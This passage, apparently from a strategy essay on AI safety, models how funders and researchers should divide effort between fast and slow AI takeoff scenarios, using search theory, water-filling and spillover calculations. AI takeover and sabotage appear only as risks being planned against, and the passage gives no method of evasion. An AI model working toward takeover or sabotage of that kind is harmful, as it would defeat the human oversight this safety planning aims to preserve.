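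The larger weakness is that the 2035 advantage comes largely from the numbers for values and reflection, which Taylor describes as "illegible guesses". On the first two factors alone, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more than the 2027 one for Taylor and 6% more for MacAskill. Raising Taylor's guesses for values and reflection by five points in 2027 and lowering them by five in 2035 would put 2027 ahead, at 0.25 to 0.23.

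MacAskill and Taylor at first expected later arrivals to lead to better futures, because early ones seemed so chaotic, but they became much less sure after considering China. They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or Forethought's own estimates made on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They think including $K$ at all matters more than the values they chose for it.

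The result also depends on counting only near-best futures, a moral assumption that many people would reject because it gives a peaceful, prosperous but morally mediocre world the same score as an AI takeover. A planner could instead give half the value of a near-best future to a world that avoids takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes but then fails on values or reflection. The 2035 future would then be only about 10% more valuable than the 2027 one on Taylor's numbers, and 9% on MacAskill's. A planner with ordinary views about what makes a future good could reasonably leave $V$ the same in both scenarios.

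### What they recommend

The recommendations combine these values with the authors' judgements about how far different people could reduce the risk.

| Who | Date to focus on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and policy experts who can start work on takeover risk now | 2027, or soon after | They can plausibly reduce risk by 30–50% more there, enough to offset the less valuable future |
| Funders of work on takeover risk | Close to 2035 | Money is harder to spend well at short notice, and the future is worth more |
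| People improving the future if no takeover happens | 2045, tentatively | Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover, so the improvements are more likely to matter |

The best actions also depend on when AI arrives. Investing in today's leading AI companies is most useful if AI arrives soon, before a crash or a new competitor can reduce their value. Building up AI safety research in China is more useful if AI arrives later, because the work takes a long time and China's attitude is more likely to matter by then. These recommendations don't account for how likely each date is, so anyone who accepts the November forecasts for 2027 has a further reason to work on scenarios where AI arrives early.

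The third recommendation depends heavily on takeover risk. If the chance of success is 10% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one, as assumed earlier, the same improvement to the future is worth seven times as much after a slow takeoff. But in an online comment, MacAskill puts existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the definition. If takeover risk were 10% on short timelines and 1% on long ones, an improvement would be only 1.1 times as likely to matter on long timelines. That small advantage could easily disappear, because Forethought is unsure whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or short ones. People would understand the problems better by 2045, but they would probably have less influence over the leading AI projects.

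Published replies to the note are few and short. One reader welcomed it and thought the field neglects medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social biases. Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay rather than to this note, said the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that much more work should go into improving the future and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but is very uncertain. Another commenter on Ord's essay complained that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. That complaint is fair, since preventing coups, for instance, can't wait until 2045 if Taylor is right that the American coup risk is highest in 2027.

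### From arrival dates to takeoff speed

Suppose the fast takeoff in the two-scenario example has the value of MacAskill and Taylor's 2027 future, and the slow takeoff has the value of their 2035 future. If success after a slow takeoff is worth 1.3 times as much as success after a fast one, the fast takeoff's share of the 100 units falls from 76 to 59. If it is worth 1.54 times as much, the share falls to 50. The first unit should still go to the fast takeoff, because even at the higher ratio it does nearly three times as much expected good there. The next section explains how to calculate these shares.

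If the ranking were reversed, and success after a fast takeoff were worth 1.54 times as much, the whole budget should go to the fast-takeoff scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think this change of mind could happen overnight, and it would move half of the money.

These shares are only illustrations, because much of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the later date rather than the speed of takeoff. A slow takeoff that starts in 2028 doesn't allow eight extra years of philosophy or give China eight years to catch up, though it might still make a coup harder. With Taylor's 2027 balance of power but the 2035 coup risk, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration rises from 76% to about 87%. If nothing else changed, success would be worth 1.13 times as much in the slow takeoff as in the fast one, and the fast takeoff would get 68 units. Even that may overstate the effect of speed, since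 Taylor's coup risk falls partly because the world has had longer to prepare.

The ratios could also be too low. Each date covers both fast and slow takeoffs, and mixing them hides part of any difference between the two. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 45% of early takeoffs are fast and 15% of late ones are. If takeoff speed were the only reason the late future was worth 1.3 times as much, the value of success after a fast takeoff, $F$, and after a slow one, $S$, would satisfy

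$$0.15F+0.85S=1.3\,(0.45F+0.55S).$$

This makes $S$ about 3.2 times $F$, and the fast takeoff's share drops to 18 units. The same calculation with 1.54 makes $S$ about 180 times $F$, which is absurd. Given these shares of fast takeoffs, at least some of MacAskill's ratio must therefore come from the date itself.

The later scenario may not be the slower one. MacAskill and Taylor expect it to be, but in the same comment, MacAskill leans towards thinking that speeding up AI now would be mildly good, partly because an earlier takeoff would be slower. Computing power would be scarcer, so software improvements alone couldn't advance AI as far. The two views are compatible because the effect of a late arrival depends on what caused the delay. MacAskill thinks the timing of the takeoff matters much less than how it happens and how people govern it.

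A slow takeoff might even lead to a worse future than a fast one. One writer argues, with moderate confidence, that ordinary humans would die out within a few decades of a fairly smooth takeoff, even if AI began roughly under control and Earth had special protection. The writer expects institutions designed for people to give way to an economy too fast and complicated for humans to take part in. If such dangers made success after a slow takeoff worth half as much as success after a fast one, all 100 units should go to the fast takeoff.

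## Calculating the split

When returns diminish in every scenario, each unit of effort should go to the scenario where its marginal value is highest. At first, all effort goes to one scenario. As effort builds up there, the value of the next unit falls until it equals the value of a first unit in the next-best scenario. From then on, the planner divides additional effort between the two so that their marginal values stay equal.

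### The rule for diminishing returns

Improving a worse plan shows why this works. If all 100 units in the two-scenario example went to the fast takeoff, moving one to the slow takeoff would gain about $0.0010\,kV$, the difference between the marginal values calculated earlier. Moving a second would gain slightly less, because marginal value rises in the scenario that loses effort and falls in the one that receives it. Moving more units helps only until the two marginal values are equal.

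A planner can't take effort away from a scenario that has none of the planner's effort in it. A scenario without funding may therefore have a lower marginal value than the others, but never a higher one. In symbols, the best plan satisfies

$$p_sV_sf_s'(b_s+x_s)=\lambda\quad\text{if }x_s>0,\qquad\qquad p_sV_sf_s'(b_s+x_s)\le\lambda\quad\text{if }x_s=0.$$

$\lambda$ (lambda) is the marginal value that all the funded scenarios share. It is also the value of one more unit of budget, so a funder can compare it with other uses of the money. If a unit would do more good than $\lambda$ outside AI safety, the safety budget is too large. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, explains $\lambda$ as a cut-off rate of return that the planner gradually lowers. At a high cut-off, only the best option gets any effort. As the cut-off falls, the planner gives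 more effort to the options already funded and adds others, until the budget runs out.

These conditions are a case of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which apply to many problems that limit a planner's choices. According to TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, William Karush derived them in a little-noticed 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker rediscovered them in 1951. Any plan that meets the conditions is optimal if returns diminish everywhere, but such a plan can be very bad if returns accelerate.

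### Koopman's search problem

The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out the same structure for the US Navy during the Second World War, when it needed to find submarines with a limited number of ships and aircraft. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives Koopman's model step by step. A target lies in one of two regions, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the regions have areas $A_1$ and $A_2$. The searchers have enough effort to sweep a total area $E$, and they choose how to split it into $x_1$ for the first region and $x_2$ for the second.

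Koopman assumed that the searchers' path is partly random, so they sometimes sweep the same water twice. If the target is in region $i$, the chance of finding it is then

$$1-e^{-x_i/A_i}.$$

Sweeping an area equal to the whole region gives a 63% chance, and doing twice as much gives 86%. The searchers want to maximise

$$p_1\left(1-e^{-x_1/A_1}\right)+p_2\left(1-e^{-x_2/A_2}\right)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x_1+x_2=E.$$

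The marginal value of effort in region $i$ is $(p_i/A_i)\,e^{-x_i/A_i}$. Before the search starts this is just $p_i/A_i$, the probability per square mile. The search should therefore begin where the probability is densest, even if the target is more likely to be in the other region. If region 1 is the denser one, it receives all the effort until

$$x_1=A_1\ln\frac{p_1/A_1}{p_2/A_2},$$

at which point its marginal value has fallen to that of region 2. Any further effort divides in proportion to the two areas, because that lowers both marginal values at the same rate.

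*Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) gives an example in which the target has a 40% chance of being in a region that makes up a fifth of the total area. If the total area is 100 square miles and 50 units of effort are available, then under Koopman's formula the first 20 or so units go to the small region, which ends up with slightly more than half of the total effort.

| Plan | Effort in small region | Effort in large region | Chance of finding the target |
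|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the likelier region | 0 | 50 | 28% |
| Everything in the denser region | 50 | 0 | 37% |
| Even coverage of the whole area | 10 | 40 | 39% |
| Equal marginal values | 26 | 24 | 45% |

The large region is like the slow takeoff. Both are more likely than their alternatives, but each unit of effort spent on them achieves less, because of area in the search problem and baseline effort in the takeoff problem.

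Koopman saw wider uses for the method, writing in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) that the problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks comes up constantly in operations research. The rule also doesn't depend on his exponential formula. De Guenin extended it to other detection functions in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) while working for an oil company, since the exponential suits many military searches better than it suits prospecting.

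Searchers often have to plan one day at a time, as funders plan one grant round at a time. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains that this need not make the search less effective. Several small searches can do as well as one large search with the same total effort, provided each is optimal given what the earlier ones covered. The guide's exception is a boat adrift between Miami and Bimini. Within a couple of days the current will carry it into the open Atlantic, where it is much harder to find, so the planner may have to accept worse odds on the first day to stop it leaving the strait. A funder who expects some kind of work to become impossible after a certain date has a similar reason to look beyond the current round.

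### Solving the two-scenario example

With logarithmic returns, the marginal values in the example are $0.3\,kV/(20+x)$ for the fast takeoff and $0.7\,kV/(200+y)$ for the slow one, where $x$ and $y$ are the planner's units in each. The fast takeoff starts well ahead. It receives everything until its marginal value has fallen to the $0.0035\,kV$ of a first unit in the slow takeoff:

$$\frac{0.3}{20+x}=\frac{0.7}{200}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx 65.7.$$

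The first 65.7 units or so therefore go to the fast takeoff. After that, the two marginal values stay equal only if total effort in the two scenarios stays in the ratio 30:70, so the remaining 34.3 units are divided in that ratio, with 10.3 going to the fast takeoff and 24 to the slow one. The final split is 76 units for the fast takeoff and 24 for the slow takeoff.

A shorter way to get the same answer is to add the budget to everyone else's work, which gives $100+20+200=320$ units, and divide the sum in proportion to the probabilities. The fast takeoff should have a total of 96 units and the slow one 224. Subtracting the baselines of 20 and 200 leaves 76 units of the budget for the fast takeoff and 24 for the slow one. If success is worth more in one scenario, the totals should be proportional to probability times value instead. For example, if success after a slow takeoff is worth 1.3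 times as much, the ratio is 0.30 to 0.91, which gives the 59 units for the fast takeoff mentioned earlier.

The shortcut fails if a scenario's share comes out smaller than its baseline. With a budget of 50, the sum is 270 and the slow takeoff's share would be 189, which is less than the 200 units of work others are already doing on it. The planner can't remove any of that work, so all 50 units go to the fast takeoff.

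Communications engineers solve almost the same problem when they divide a transmitter's power among channels. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues give each channel a rate of $\log(\alpha_i+x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the power it receives and $\alpha_i$ has the same role as the baseline here. The name comes from picturing water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. For the takeoff example, the tank has a fast section 0.3 wide, with its floor at $20/0.3\approx67$, and a slow section 0.7 wide, with its floor at $200/0.7\approx286$. A hundred units of water fill the fast section first, then spill into the slow one and settle at a height of 320. Dividing $kV$ by that height gives $\lambda$. If $k$ were 0.1, one more unit of budget would raise the overall chance of success by about 0.03 percentage points.

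Other ways of dividing the 100 units do less good, but some of them only slightly less.

| Fast | Slow | Expected gain | Loss compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 24 | $0.550\,kV$ | None |
| 100 | 0 | $0.538\,kV$ | 2% |
| 50 | 50 | $0.532\,kV$ | 3% |
| 30 | 70 | $0.485\,kV$ | 12% |
| 0 | 100 | $0.284\,kV$ | 48% |

Near the best split, the marginal values are almost equal, so moving a few units from one scenario to the other barely changes the total value. A planner who allocates 60 units where the formula gives 76 loses very little. Dividing the budget by probability alone, at 30:70, loses more, and putting everything into the more likely scenario loses nearly half of the achievable value.

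The 76:24 split will look wrong in hindsight whether takeoff is fast or slow. If it is slow, the 24 units will have added $0.11k$ to the chance of success, when all 100 would have added $0.41k$. If it is fast, the 76 units will have added $1.57k$ out of a possible $1.79k$. The same is true of searches, since the real chance of finding the target depends only on the effort spent where the target is. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, argues that no method can find a plan that maximises this real chance at every moment. The rule gives the best plan for the planner's probabilities, so the plan will be poor if those probabilities are badly wrong.

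### Who should concentrate

A donor with a single unit should put all of it into the fast takeoff. Spending it there lowers the marginal value from $0.0150\,kV$ to $0.0143\,kV$, which is still four times the marginal value in the slow takeoff. *The one charity theorem*, an informal essay on giving, argues that any small budget should go to a single option. Every smooth returns curve is nearly a straight line over a short enough stretch, so a small sum does the most good if it all goes where the line is steepest. The essay argues that a donor who is unsure which option is steepest should still give everything to their best guess, because the expected value already includes that uncertainty.

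Whether a donor is small enough to concentrate depends on the gap between the marginal values, which is wide in the example. Anyone with fewer than 66 units should put them all into work on the fast takeoff, even though 66 units is more than three times the 20 that others contribute. If others raised their contribution to 80 units, a donor with 10 units would be large enough to split them, but the marginal values would be so close that the donor's choice would hardly matter.

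A dominant funder is in a different position because its own spending changes the marginal value of work on each scenario. If Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, put everything into preparing for fast takeoffs, it would probably keep funding that work far past the point where the next grant could do more elsewhere. The case for spreading effort across scenarios is even stronger for the field as a whole, because most of what one researcher counts as baseline is other safety researchers' work, which the field can redirect. Only the work of outsiders, such as engineers making products more reliable, remains fixed.

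Two people with the same beliefs can therefore give different advice. One might tell a graduate student to work only on fast takeoffs, while the other tells a large foundation to fund work on both fast and slow ones. The advice to the student stops holding if too many students follow it.

### Many small actors who reason alike

If a hundred researchers each have one unit of effort to allocate, and each uses baselines of 20 and 200 that leave out the other ninety-nine, all of them will choose the fast takeoff. The resulting split is 100:0 instead of the optimal 76:24, which loses only 2% of the possible gain. But with a thousand such researchers, the optimal split would be 346:654, and putting all thousand on the fast takeoff would lose 38% of the gain.

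*Dialogue on Donation Splitting*, a discussion between two people in the effective altruism community, covers the same problem with money. A thousand donors have $1,000 each and agree that charity A is currently better than charity B. Charity A will run into diminishing returns after a few hundred thousand dollars, so the best split is $700,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If each donor gives to the better charity without knowing what the others are doing, A gets everything. The donors could avoid this by each giving $700 to A and $300 to B. They could also take turns, each giving the full $1,000 to one charity after checking a running total.

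Researchers can't split their effort as easily as donors can split their money, but they can get a similar result by choosing at random. If each of the hundred researchers picks the fast takeoff with a probability of 76%, the number who do so will usually be within four or five of 76, which is close enough to lose almost no expected value.

The other participant in the dialogue was not convinced that individuals should split. He argued that someone who knows roughly what others will give has the most effect by giving everything to whichever option will be best after those donations. He also doubted that donors think similarly enough for one person's choice to be much evidence of what the rest will choose. His opponent came to see the problem as small to medium rather than medium to large, and noticed that the solution could create a similar problem. If donors avoid their favourite charity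 because they expect too many others to give to it, they may all do so and leave it underfunded.

A large funder who acts last can repair most of these mistakes. Commenters on the dialogue pointed out that big funds can wait to hear what charities have received and then fill the gaps. In the takeoff example, suppose a funder always tops up both scenarios to the best split. If a donor gives one extra unit to the fast takeoff, the funder moves 0.7 of a unit to the slow one. If the donor gives it to the slow takeoff instead, the funder moves 0.3 of a unit to the fast one. The final totals are the same, so the donor might as well choose on other grounds, such as knowing a good research group.

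This assumes that everyone is trying to do the most good. Scientists also want credit, and they get little for a problem that somebody else solves first. According to *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), there is no general reason to expect scientists with these motives to divide their field's effort in the best way. Safety researchers may crowd into the most prestigious topic even when they know exactly how crowded each topic is.

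### Threshold returns

The calculations so far rely on diminishing returns. Now suppose that each takeoff has a known threshold, below which work achieves nothing, and that others' work will leave the fast takeoff 90 units short of its threshold and the slow takeoff 80 units short. The probabilities are still 30% and 70%, and the budget is 100 units.

| Fast | Slow | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
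| 0 | 100 | $0.7\,V$ |
| 100 | 0 | $0.3\,V$ |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 76 | 24 | 0 |

The whole budget should go to the slow takeoff. That leaves a surplus of twenty units there, but twenty are too few to do any good in the fast takeoff. The even split and the 76:24 split both achieve nothing here, although the even split was within 3% of the best plan under logarithmic returns.

A planner who relies on the rule of equal marginal values can miss this. With 50 units in each scenario, one more unit would achieve nothing in either, so both marginal values are zero and the even split satisfies the rule. The planner has to compare complete plans. A small change in the numbers can reverse the answer. If the slow takeoff were 101 units short, the whole budget should go to the fast one. With 170 units and the original shortfalls, the planner could secure success in both. A funder who planned only one round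 of 50 units at a time might never start, even though two rounds together would be enough for the slow takeoff.

Concentration is also best when returns accelerate smoothly, because each unit of effort makes the next one in the same scenario more valuable. If each scenario can absorb only a limited amount, the planner should fill some of them completely and leave at most one partly filled. Choosing which ones to fill is easy with two scenarios but can be very hard with many. *Robust Extensible Bin Packing and Revisiting a Convex Knapsack Problem* (2025) proves that a simple version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

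A donor with one unit may still make a difference when there is a threshold. *The one charity theorem* gives the example of Kickstarter, where a project gets its money only if pledges reach a target. Nobody knows how much others will pledge, so each small pledge has some chance of being the one that reaches the target. Suppose other donors might add any whole number of units from 0 to 159 to the slow takeoff, all equally likely. The chance that they stop at 79, one unit short, is then 1 in 160, so the donor's unit has an expected value of $0.7\,V/160$.

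### When the threshold is uncertain

Not knowing how much effort success requires can reverse the advice to concentrate. Keep the average shortfalls at 90 and 80 units, but let the fast takeoff be equally likely to need 40 or 140 more, and the slow takeoff 50 or 110. Putting all 100 units into the slow takeoff now succeeds only if it needs 50, which gives an expected gain of $0.5\times0.7\,V=0.35\,V$. An even split is enough for the lower requirement in both scenarios, and gives

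$$0.5\times0.3\,V+0.5\times0.7\,V=0.5\,V.$$

The plan that achieved nothing when the thresholds were known is now the best one, because the first 50 units of effort assigned to the slow takeoff have a good chance of being enough, and the next 50 add nothing there.

Uncertainty doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the slow takeoff were equally likely to need any amount up to 160 units, and the fast takeoff any amount up to 180. Each unit spent on a scenario would then add the same chance of success as the one before it, and the whole budget should again go to the slow takeoff, where each unit has a higher return. Dividing can make sense when small requirements are likelier than large ones, because the first units spent on a scenario are then the most likely to make the difference. If requirements follow an exponential distribution, for example, the chance of success follows Koopman's detection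 formula, with the average requirement in place of the area. With average requirements of 80 units for the slow takeoff and 90 for the fast, the first 77 units go to the slow takeoff, which ends up with 88 units to the fast takeoff's 12. This split gains only half a percentage point of $V$ over putting everything into the slow takeoff.

With S-shaped returns, several splits may satisfy the equal-marginal rule. *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives* (2022) studies this problem for options with identical curves. The candidates for the best plan give some options nothing, fund others to the limit and give the rest equal amounts. For two equally likely takeoffs with the same curve and baseline, a planner would therefore compare an even split with putting everything into one. If each takeoff probably requires about 80 more units, the planner should put a budget of 100 into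 one takeoff but split a budget of 200 evenly.

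## Allowing for work that helps in several scenarios, can be redirected, or changes the takeoff

The calculations so far count each unit of work in only one scenario, but many projects would help in more than one. Software that monitors AI agents for sabotage could be useful whether takeoff lasts eight weeks or eight years. Planners can also move people to a different problem once they know more about which scenario they are in, and some work may change how likely each scenario is.

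### Adding spillovers to the formula

A spillover is the fraction of work aimed at one scenario that also counts in another. Let $\sigma_{FS}$ be the fraction of fast-takeoff work that counts in a slow takeoff, and $\sigma_{SF}$ the fraction of slow-takeoff work that counts in a fast one. If the planner in the two-scenario example aims $x$ units at the fast takeoff and $y$ at the slow one, the total effort in each is

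$$\text{fast: }\;20+x+\sigma_{SF}\,y\qquad\qquad\text{slow: }\;200+y+\sigma_{FS}\,x.$$

The baselines stay at 20 and 200 because they already include what other people's work contributes to each scenario. Much of the 200 is work people would do during the slow takeoff itself, so that part would not exist in a fast one.

| Fast-takeoff work that counts in slow | Slow-takeoff work that counts in fast | Best split, fast to slow | Loss from keeping 76:24 |
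|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76:24 | None |
| 50% | 10% | 100:0 | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 82:18 | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 2:98 | 8% |

The direction of the spillover matters much more than its size. If half of fast-takeoff work carries over and a tenth of slow-takeoff work does, moving one unit from slow to fast adds 0.9 units to the fast total and takes only 0.5 from the slow one. With the fractions swapped, the same move adds 0.5 and takes away 0.9. When it is best to fund both scenarios, the split satisfies

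$$(1-\sigma_{SF})\,m_F=(1-\sigma_{FS})\,m_S,$$

where $m_F$ and $m_S$ are the marginal values of effort that counts in the fast and slow takeoffs. Only the part that fails to carry over affects the split. If all work counted fully in both scenarios, every split would be equally good.

In these cases, the best split ranges from 100:0 to 2:98, but a planner who ignored spillovers and kept to 76:24 would lose at most 8% of the achievable gain, because work aimed at a scenario that doesn't happen still helps somewhat in the one that does.

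Spillovers can make it a mistake to plan one small round at a time. When a tenth of fast-takeoff work and half of slow-takeoff work also help in the other scenario, the first unit does more good as fast-takeoff work ($0.0154\,kV$ against $0.0110\,kV$), and so do about the next 27. But a planner with 100 units should put only two into fast-takeoff work, because half of a large slow-takeoff programme also helps in a fast takeoff. A funder who decided unit by unit would find this out too late, although the mistake would lose only about 1% of the gain.

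Some projects aren't aimed at a particular scenario. Suppose a unit of general-purpose work counts as $g$ units in each takeoff. At the 76:24 split, additional effort is worth the same in both, so a general-purpose unit beats a specialised one if $g$ is above one half. Before the planner has spent anything, $g$ has to be above 0.81, because most of the available value is in the fast takeoff. A small donor should therefore set a higher bar for general-purpose work than a large funder. Cotton-Barratt suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival, rather than a single strategy meant to handle both well. For a large funder, that is good advice only if the single strategy would be less than half as useful in each case as work specialised for it.

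### Whether urgent work carries over better

People who favour working on short timelines often argue that this work would mostly still help if timelines were long, while work aimed at long timelines would help much less if they were short. Research on overseeing AI systems would help if advanced AI came soon, and most of it would still help if AI came late, but outreach to schoolchildren helps only if advanced AI is years away. If spillovers between takeoff scenarios were also mostly in one direction, the 100:0 split would be about right.

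Work aimed at a fast takeoff may be more useful in a slow one than the reverse. Monitoring tools and emergency plans that are ready before a fast takeoff would also be ready before a slow one, whereas a plan to spend four years studying the first human-level systems is no use in a takeoff that lasts two months. But the same tool may be less valuable in a slow takeoff, because people might have time to build a better one.

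Another limit is nearsightedness, which Ord discussed in a 2014 essay on when to do work on existential risk. Research on the inner workings of today's language models could lose most of its value if AI arrived late and a different kind of system had replaced them. Forethought likewise expects detailed plans built around current techniques to be most valuable on short timelines.

The spillover could be negative. Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early arrival became too prominent and seemed too confident, it would look silly when AI failed to appear on schedule, and people would pay less attention to the later risk. He thought it should be possible to guard against this. If every ten units of fast-takeoff work cancelled one unit of slow-takeoff work, and nothing else carried over, the best split in the example would be 68:32 instead of 76:24.

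Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work on early arrival and work on late arrival would not influence each other. He called the assumption unrealistic and said he didn't know in which direction it biased the answer. His uncertainty was justified, because spillovers can move the split of effort to either extreme.

Historical evidence could narrow the range. The project described by the Future of Life Institute planned to estimate nearsightedness from old predictions about how to deal with problems that were then approaching, and to ask experts for other inputs. A similar study of AI safety could check how many projects from 2015 today's safety teams use. That would show reasonably well how work ages, but little about how it transfers between takeoff speeds, since no takeoff has finished. To estimate transfer, a funder could ask reviewers to rate each grant twice, once assuming a six-month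 takeoff and once assuming a four-year one, without telling them which the applicant had in mind. The ratings would at least show whether experts agree on which takeoff speed makes a grant more valuable.

### Moving people from early problems to later ones

Planners don't have to decide today how to divide all their effort. In a toy case from 2023, a central planner directs the only 500 people working on the problem. Advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty, and the planner wants the total work on each possibility to be proportional to its probability.

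Assigning 250 people to each date favors the later one. If the first ten years pass without advanced AI, all 500 can spend the next ten on the later date, which would then have received 7,500 person-years, compared with 2,500 for the early date. To make the totals equal, all 500 have to work on the early date first, which gives each date 5,000 person-years.

Matching effort to probability is more than a matter of fairness, because it is the best policy under logarithmic returns when there is no baseline. Suppose there are two equal periods with one unit of effort in each, and the early scenario has probability $p$. If a share $e$ of the first period's effort goes to the early scenario, the later one receives the remaining $1-e$ and then the whole of the second period. The planner maximises

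$$p\ln e+(1-p)\ln(2-e)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{p}{e}=\frac{1-p}{2-e}\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=2p.$$

The early scenario should get a share of effort equal to twice its probability, capped at 100%. At a probability of 50% it gets all the effort, as in the 500-person case, and at 30% it gets 60%.

If the field grows, the share is even larger. In the earlier calculation with 25% annual growth, people do 8,400 researcher-years of safety work by the end of a six-month takeoff and 26,400 by the end of a four-year one. Suppose someone could direct the whole field and switch everyone to slow-takeoff problems after six months. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, fast-takeoff problems should get 30% of the 26,400 researcher-years, or about 7,900, which is 94% of the work done before the switch.

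Adding this to the argument from neglectedness would be double counting, because the work people could do later in a slow takeoff is what makes its baseline large. A planner who has entered 200 for that baseline has already allowed for this later work, and should adjust further only for their own future budget.

The toy case leaves out the output lost when people switch to different work. Someone who has spent ten years on emergency containment may not be very good at treaty design. If people who switch lose half of their output in the second period, the best share of first-period effort for a scenario with a 30% probability falls from 60% to 40%. If they can't switch at all, it falls to 30%. Money is easier to move. A funder can spend it all in the first period or save it for the second, so when to spend becomes a separate question, which the Center on Long-Term Risk model addresses.

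### Projects that have to start early

The case for urgent work first depends on being able to do the other work later without much loss. Forethought's note objects that not all work for long timelines can be "costlessly deferred". Suppose effort on the later scenario counts $m$ times as much if it starts in the first period. The later scenario's total becomes $m(1-e)+1$, and the best share for the early one is

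$$e=p\times\frac{1+m}{m}.$$

If starting early doubles the value of work on the later scenario, an earlier scenario with a probability of 30% should get 45% of the first period's effort, down from 60%. Its share never falls below 30%, however large the advantage of starting early. If early work on the later scenario is worth less than 43% of what the same work would be worth in the second period, that work should wait until then, and the earlier scenario should get all of the first period's effort.

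Ord thought $m$ could be very large or very small, depending on the work. Because of nearsightedness, specific research done decades ahead might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growing the field or correcting its course might have ten times as much. The formula puts everyone on the early scenario when $m$ is one tenth, but only 33% when $m$ is ten. So the result for a laboratory researcher is of little use in deciding whether an organiser should start a training programme.

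The tenfold advantage now looks too high for most growth projects. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. When he wrote, surveyed experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and he expected about 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. At 25% annual growth, the top of Forethought's historical range, a hundredfold increase takes about 21 years. Doubling takes about three years at that rate, or seven at 10%. Growth projects can still be worthwhile, but for anyone who expects advanced AI around 2030, a multiplier closer to two than to a hundred is more reasonable.

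Projects made of consecutive steps, such as international agreements, are different because they must start early enough to finish every step. If a treaty needs six years of negotiation, trials and ratification, and takeoff starts in ten, work on it can wait at most four years. Hiring more people in the last year won't make up for a later start. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes the same point about research, where two teams doing the same work produce little more than one. Extra researchers speed things up only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. This limits how far adding many AI workers late could make up for a missed start.

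Ord was less certain about consecutive steps than about the other factors in his essay. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he wasn't sure how far ahead research has to begin. Consecutive steps are a good reason to start particular projects now, but a weak reason to shift the whole field's effort towards slow takeoffs, because most research can probably start later than work on a treaty can.

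A slow project can also be the better choice despite the risk that it finishes too late. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI makes a five-year project irrelevant before it produces results, the project keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still better than the quick alternative if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. If the chance is 50%, it has to do more than twice as much good. In an August interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results quickly. His view seems right even if timelines are much shorter than he expects, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

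### Changing the speed of takeoff

In all of these calculations, the planner treats the 30% chance of a fast takeoff as fixed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that this is a mistake for anyone whose choices affect that chance. They advised technical researchers to prepare for fast takeoffs, but also advised people to push towards slow ones whenever they could. The two recommendations are compatible because a researcher improving a containment method can reasonably ask how useful it would be in a fast takeoff, while a policymaker who asks only that question will overlook the benefit of preventing one.

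Let $p$ be the probability of a fast takeoff, and $q_F$ and $q_S$ the chances of success in each. If success is worth $V$ in both, the expected value is

$$W=\big[\,p\,q_F+(1-p)\,q_S\,\big]V.$$

With the chances of success used earlier, 10% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one, moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow adds $0.01\times(0.70-0.10)\,V=0.006\,V$. Raising the chance of success in the fast takeoff by two percentage points adds $0.3\times0.02\,V$, which is also $0.006\,V$. The value of changing which scenario happens depends on how well each would go by default, but this matters for dividing safety work between scenarios only where it affects how much extra work would improve the outcome.

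Considering how a technology might change the takeoff can reverse a judgement about it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain and would probably be hard to understand and control. Anyone who assumes a fast takeoff should therefore oppose it. But an opaque system may also find it harder to improve itself, so developing neuromorphic AI might make a fast takeoff less likely. They concluded that safety advocates should perhaps prefer it. The argument works only if the benefit from this effect on speed outweighs the loss of control, and they estimated neither.

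Preparing for a fast takeoff could also make one more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI might encourage people to build it. If $k$ is 0.1, the first unit of fast-takeoff work in the example is worth $0.0015\,V$. Raising the probability of a fast takeoff by a quarter of a percentage point would cancel that benefit.

Preparing for a fast takeoff reduces the gain from avoiding one. With $k$ at 0.1, the 76:24 split raises the chance of success from 10% to about 26% in the fast takeoff and from 70% to 71% in the slow one. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the fast takeoff to the slow one is then worth $0.0045\,V$ instead of $0.006\,V$. Another unit of safety work would add about $0.0003\,V$, so the planner should use it to influence takeoff speed only if that would shift the probability by more than about 0.07 percentage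 points. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a researcher-year of policy work would shift it.

### Whether a slowed takeoff is a safe one

The 70% chance of success applies to takeoffs that are slow for the reasons the planner had in mind when estimating it. It may not apply to a takeoff that governments slow by law. Gan argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that extra time is valuable only if safety researchers use it to develop protections. In Gan's model, running an AI system of a given capability adds risk every month, and each advance to a stronger system adds more. A slower takeoff involves the same number of advances over more months, so it would be more dangerous than a fast one if safety research achieved nothing.

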